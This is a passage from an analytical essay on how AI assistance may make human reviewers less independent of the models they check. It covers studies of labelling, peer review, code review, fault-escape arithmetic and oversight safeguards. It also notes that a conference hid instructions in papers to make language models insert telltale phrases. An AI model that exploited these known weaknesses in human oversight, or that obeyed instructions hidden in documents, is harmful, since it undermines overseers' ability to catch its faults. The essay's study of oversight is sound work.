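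Even if concepts do narrow, the effect on oversight depends on the direction in which they narrow. Suppose half of cases are easy and half are hard, and an AI model's work has faults in 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones. If a human checker misses 10% of faults in both kinds of case, faults escape in 1% of all cases. Now suppose that after a year with the model she approaches problems much as it does, and misses 2% of faults in easy cases and 18% in hard ones. Faults would then escape in 1.64% of cases. An ordinary test of her skill, with faults spread evenly over the cases, would show no change because she would still miss 10% of them.

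The model might also make her a better checker. If her miss rates were 1% and 9%, a fault would escape in only 0.82% of cases, fewer than when she was independent. Losing independence is therefore harmful only if better checking doesn't make up for it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people adopt a model's errors. It used 179 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts moved towards those that three language models later gave for the same questions, but movement towards the true outcome could explain this. After accounting for that, the estimated movement was 0.023 of the gap between a forecast and the models' (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), or about 0.2 percentage points for a forecast ten points away.

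This is weak evidence that models have no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them. Spiro also took the later forecasts from early 2023, only about two months after ChatGPT's release. The models in the comparison didn't exist yet, and few people could have changed how they thought in that time.

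### People already share textbooks

One objection is that people weren't independent before language models either. They read the same textbooks and pick up the same professional habits, and Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without a model. A model might only replace one source of shared mistakes with another.

Ghanem replies that human checkers don't need to be independent of one another, as long as they don't tend to miss what the builder gets wrong. Reviewers who all have the same gaps could still catch a model's faults if the model's gaps were elsewhere. Ghanem expects people and models to have different gaps because they learn in different ways from different material. Ghanem's evidence is that altered images that reliably fool image-recognition systems affect people much less, and only when people see them briefly.

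The reply is right about what to measure, but images are a poor guide to mistakes in code or arguments. Language models learn from human writing and may learn human mistakes with it. In 2026, some of the agents' programs failed because of an assumption about comparing angles, very like one that four of the students had made. Spiro also found that forecasters' errors before ChatGPT varied across topics in much the same way as the models' errors (r = 0.87), although the comparison covered only five topics (p = 0.053).

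Human checkers are therefore probably not fully independent of a model even before they use it, and the question is how much less independent they become by using it. An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to work for several months with an assistant, with a shared textbook or with neither. All the reviewers would then look, without help, for faults made by the assistant's model and by other builders. If the assistant had narrowed its users' concepts towards its blind spots, they would do worse than the other groups specifically on its model's faults. If the textbook group did equally badly on those faults, the objection would be right. The researchers would have to hide the model's verdicts during the test, because seeing a verdict first can sway even a reviewer whose concepts haven't changed.

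### Checks that don't share the model's habits

The last premise, that no other check makes up for what people miss, is the easiest to challenge. Using varied models is one partial remedy. Each of the 12 models that Nogueira and colleagues tested gained more from voting with other models than with copies of itself. But Ghanem warns that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent, and recommends remeasuring each pair's ratio whenever either model changes.

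Some tools don't learn from text. A static analyser searches a program for known kinds of error without running it, and a fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Neither depends on what a language model has learned about normal code, but each detects only certain kinds of fault. A fuzzer finds faults that crash a program, but it may miss one that sends private data to the wrong person without causing a crash.

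Automated checking can work very well within such limits. Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help.

A formal proof goes further than testing because it can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Researchers have proved this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and other software, and on the specification being right.

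Tests that people write before the code also provide an outside standard. Such tests caught every fault in Zietsman's experiments, but the person who wrote the tests knew where the faults were. If a model writes both the program and its tests, the same mistake about what someone wanted may appear in both.

None of these methods can show whether the specification describes what the system should do. Ghanem leaves that decision to the people the system is for, along with responsibility for the results and the power to stop the system. As tools take over more of the routine checking, this decision is the part of oversight that depends most on people's concepts. A proof could show that a program correctly counts every motor vehicle on a town's main street, but not whether the town should count bicycles as traffic. If the people who write the specification and the people who review it have all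 come to think of traffic as only motor vehicles, the program will pass every check even though it leaves out bicycles.

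## Human reviewers who work with the model's help

People who check an AI system's work often consult a model while they do it, sometimes the one that produced the work. Suppose an official in the town reviews an AI-written report, which finds that closing the main street cut traffic by a fifth. The report counted only motor vehicles. The official might fail to object for any of three reasons.

| Failure | What the official does | How a test could reveal it |
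|---|---|---|
| Deference | Wonders about bicycles but accepts the figure because the AI is usually right | She objects when nobody shows her the AI's verdict |
| Anchoring | Checks the report herself, but looks mainly at the points the AI raised | She raises other points if she works before seeing the AI's |
| Missing concept | Never thinks of bicycles, because to her traffic means motor vehicles | She doesn't object even when she works alone |

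Unlike deference and anchoring, a reviewer's missing concept can be a case of homogenized concepts, but only if working with the model caused her to lose the concept or never learn it. Automation bias, the usual name for relying too much on a machine's output, covers deference and much of anchoring. Most studies of assisted reviewers compare people who can see a model's answer with people who can't. These studies can detect deference or anchoring, but not a change in concepts.

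### Labelling texts with suggestions

Researchers often pay people to label texts, then use the majority's labels as an answer key for scoring or training models. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens to the answer key when those people see a model's suggestions. They recruited 410 people. In the main experiment, five people in each condition labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

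When people worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they saw the suggestions. Haste doesn't seem to explain the increase. People spent 54 seconds per excerpt alone and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also did no worse on questions about their understanding of the task. This looks more like anchoring than blind deference, but the experiment can't separate the two because nobody recorded an answer before seeing GPT-4's.

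Some of the change may have been an improvement. People working alone could easily overlook a fitting label among the 20, and they often disagreed with one another, so their majority choice isn't a perfect standard. Experts who hadn't seen the suggestions would have to judge which labels were better.

The effect on GPT-4's score is clearer. The researchers used a common measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

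Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found, and F1 combines the two. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the key made by people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the key made by people who had seen its suggestions as text. The model's labels were the same both times. A developer who used the second key would rate the model much higher than one who used the first, and a developer who trained a new model on the second key would be teaching it GPT-4's way of applying the labels as if it were human judgment.

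The assisted labels could also mislead someone studying the conversations. People working alone found 4 excerpts in which a speaker's reason for a vaccine decision was "Basing decisions on data". With the model's suggestions, people found 19, which made it one of the more common motives. Schroeder and colleagues say that a concept labelled this way becomes more like the model's. This is true of the concept the data measure, but the labellers' own concepts may not have changed. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same people to label new excerpts without suggestions.

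An answer key from people who supposedly worked alone may still contain a model's judgments, because paid raters can consult a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected their raters of doing this in a small pilot, but one suspicion doesn't show how common the practice is.

### How many scientific reviews involve AI

Peer review offers evidence from real work, because several people review each paper and some conferences publish the reviews. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two AI detectors on reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference.

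| ICLR year | Reviews flagged by MELD | Reviews flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |

The detectors agreed until 2025 and then diverged. One likely reason is that they treat editing differently. When a model only polished the language of human reviews, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck 7.7%. GigaCheck also missed about a third of the reviews that five models wrote entirely by themselves, so its figures are probably too low.

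*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two other detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026. One classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 44% as human, while the other classed 5% as fully AI-generated and 34% as human. So AI probably contributed to most of these reviews, but the share it wrote entirely is very uncertain.

Surveys avoid the problems of detectors but depend on respondents' honesty. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers for another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026. Half of the 1,311 who answered said they had used a language model. Among those whom the conference had forbidden to use one, 22.5% said they had.

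### Whether reviewers find the same faults

If two reviewers find the same problems, the second adds little. Gusev had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, list the problems in each review and match those that two reviews of the same paper shared. The measure is

overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the shorter list

The overlap between two reviews is the share of problems in the shorter list that also appear in the longer one. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. The number of problems per review hardly changed, but the average number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

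AI may not explain the whole rise. The 2027 review form asked for "critical weaknesses" where the earlier form asked for "weaknesses", which could have directed reviewers towards the same main problems. Gusev tested the effect of an earlier change to the form, but not this one. Overlap between reviews that MELD did not flag also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The new form, undetected AI use and reviewers starting to think more alike could each have contributed to this increase.

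A comparison within papers is more informative because both pairs of reviewers had the same paper and form. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Style explains little of this gap. When Luna rewrote old human reviews from an outline of their points, their measured overlap rose by only 0.9 points. Gusev also applied MELD to reviews from before ChatGPT. Those with the highest scores overlapped no more than the others, so the detector doesn't simply pick out reviewers who make obvious points.

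These results are good evidence that AI-assisted reviews of the same paper overlap more in the problems they raise, though reviewers who use AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't. Models listed the problems and matched them across reviews, and nobody checked the matches against human judgments. Three other models gave similar results, but they might make the same errors as Luna.

The overlap can't show which of the three failures occurred. A reviewer who pastes in a model's list may have deferred to it or may hardly have read the paper. Another may have used the list as a starting point. Neither has necessarily lost a concept, and either might find quite different problems in the next paper without the chatbot.

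### Whether reviewers give the same scores

Models' review scores agree more with one another than with human reviewers' scores. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of 300 papers from the same conference and found that three models used a narrower part of the rating scale than people did.

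AI agents working alone may make reviews much more alike than people using AI do. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, a GPT-5.1 agent's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Among real ICLR 2026 reviews, the average was 0.486 for those that a detector classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest.

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a randomized trial of reviewers' use of language models at ICML 2026. A strict policy banned reviewers from using the models. A permissive policy let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or suggest points. The researchers randomly moved 1,686 papers to the strict policy and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive one. The average score was 3.31 out of 6 under the strict policy and 3.32 under the permissive one, and the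 spread of scores between papers was also nearly the same. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the strict policy and 26.5% under the permissive one. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

This shows that the choice of policy hardly mattered, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of AI use, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned the policy to individual reviewers. A detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the strict policy and 35% under the permissive one, so the policy may have changed only about 13 reviews in every 100. If AI use raised the score of each of those reviews by half a point, the average would rise by only 0.06. The trial can't rule out a rise of that size, since its 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071.

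The trial also didn't measure whether reviewers raised the same problems. Gusev couldn't measure this because the public records don't show which policy applied to each review. The conference's organizers have that information, so they could apply Gusev's measure to the randomized groups. That would be the best available test of whether permitting AI makes reviewers less independent.

Some reviewers noticed an influence themselves. In the survey, one said they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". That reviewer may have deferred to the model, or the model's argument may have been better.

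### Writing and reviewing code

In the best-known early experiment on code, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five programming tasks that involved security (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*). They randomly chose 33 people to have an assistant that used Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and let everyone search the web. People with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, and on every task they were more confident, on average, that their code was secure.

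The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, and none of the group differences in the main statistical model remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The result for all the tasks together fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). In an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, described in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), an assistant led to only about 10% more security bugs.

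One of Perry and colleagues' tasks shows why a missing concept is hard to identify. Participants had to write a function that opened files only from a folder called "safedir". The assistant often suggested checking whether the file's address began with that name. This check fails if the folder contains a symbolic link, a shortcut that can lead to a file elsewhere. Only 12% of participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it.

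Someone who had never heard of symbolic links couldn't have questioned the suggestion. The assistant didn't cause that ignorance, but it may have kept people from learning about the links, since some of those who solved the task securely had found the answer on the web. If many programmers skipped that search for years, fewer of them would know about symbolic links, and they would have a narrower range of concepts. A two-hour experiment can't show whether this happens.

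Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a review by GPT-4, which had caught 42% of the planted faults on average. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews contained more issues than the ones they wrote alone (11.8 compared with 7.7), but the extra issues were mostly minor. They typically found half of the planted faults, with or without GPT-4's review.

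The developers also commented on fewer different lines of code when they began from GPT-4's review (371) than when they reviewed alone (484). This is good evidence of anchoring, but it doesn't show that the developers lacked the concepts needed to find the other faults, because developers from the same group found more varied problems when they worked alone.

Anchoring seems to have cancelled the benefit of the model's help. If developers had first reviewed the code alone, they would have found half of the faults, and could then have added the 42% that GPT-4 caught. If the two had found faults independently, the total would have been 42% plus half of the remaining 58%, or 71%. If the developers had already found every fault GPT-4 caught, the total would have stayed at 50%. The developers who started from GPT-4's review did no better than this worst case. The calculation is rough because it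 combines an average with a median, but it supports the researchers' suggestion of showing the AI's review last.

### Counting all the faults caught

A less independent pair of reviewers can still find more faults if the second reviewer is good enough. Suppose a program has 20 faults and a human reviewer finds 8. A second person also finds 8, including 2 that the first reviewer found, so together they find 14. If the second reviewer is instead a model that finds 13, including 6 that the first reviewer found, the pair finds 15 despite the larger overlap.

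Language models find faults that human reviewers miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those by the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

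The percentages favour the models because the researchers told them to raise at most five criticisms per paper. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, of which 60.0% (about 2.5) were good, while human reviews averaged 8.8, of which 48.2% (about 4.2) were good. If the models had been required to write longer lists, they might have found more good criticisms or added weaker ones.

The same study found that a second model adds less than the first. Two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two people, even though the three models came from different companies. A panel of one model and two people would therefore probably cover more than a panel of three models, unless the models were much better reviewers.

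People who have received AI reviews also see them as an addition to human ones. After the AAAI-26 conference supplied both kinds, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found that 53.9% of respondents thought the AI reviews were useful, while 49.4% said the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught. In software, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. About 40% of its additional points identified real problems with code quality, but someone still had to spend time reading and rejecting the rest.

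### Safeguards for reviewers

Having reviewers judge first is the most direct remedy for deference and anchoring. Ghanem cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people overrelied on AI less often when they had to form a judgment before seeing its answer. Judging first doesn't help with a missing concept, because the first judgment will lack it too.

A trial at ICLR 2025 shows that helping reviewers after they have made a first judgment can work on a large scale. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that sent comments on almost 19,000 randomly selected reviews about an hour after reviewers had submitted them. Its designers had it point out vague, mistaken or rude remarks, but not suggest new criticisms. For example, when a reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama models, the system pointed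 to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3.

About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. Average scores did not change significantly. The trial didn't measure whether reviewers made more similar criticisms, but the system gave them little opportunity to adopt the same new ones.

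Reviewers may not like having to form their own view before they see the AI's. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company generally preferred a tool that showed them the AI's review at the start over one that answered when they asked. Seeing the AI's review at the start is more likely to anchor their judgment.

Planting faults in the work that reviewers check could keep them alert. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. Planted faults create this variation on purpose, and also provide the comparison needed for the coincident-failure ratio. But if the people who plant the faults think like the model, they will leave out the ones that reviewers are most likely to miss.

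Ghanem also recommends that reviewers practice regularly without the model, so that they are ready when it fails. This rests on Bainbridge's old argument that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice people get for the difficult moments when they must take over. The recommendation is plausible, but Ghanem cites no experiment showing that such practice keeps reviewers independent. Unaided sessions would still be a useful test, because no other safeguard discussed here could reveal a lost concept. If reviewers used to ask about bicycles when working alone but stopped, their employer would have a reason to check whether they had lost a concept.

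Reviewers who use a different model could supply some of what the others miss. A reviewer without AI is probably more independent, but a ban is a poor way to get one. ICML hid instructions in papers to make language models add telltale phrases to their output, which flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the strict policy. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted using a model. An organization that needs an unaided opinion may have to ask for it where people can't use a chatbot, or ask people who prefer to work without one. Of the reviewers ICML asked before the trial, 16% preferred the strict policy.

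### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Ghanem describes it, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can intervene or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

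Making reviewers aware of the risk does little on its own to protect their judgment. According to Ghanem, Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and is hard to train away. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions even when they were warned about it. Employers could do more by having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the model's output and giving them time to investigate when they disagree with it.

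Even a perfect remedy for automation bias wouldn't make a reviewer think of a concept the AI left out. An official who distrusts the AI might recount every car in the traffic report and still not ask about bicycles. Her colleague, who cycles to work, might notice that bicycles are missing but assume the omission was justified. He needs encouragement to trust his own judgment, and she needs him to point out the omission.
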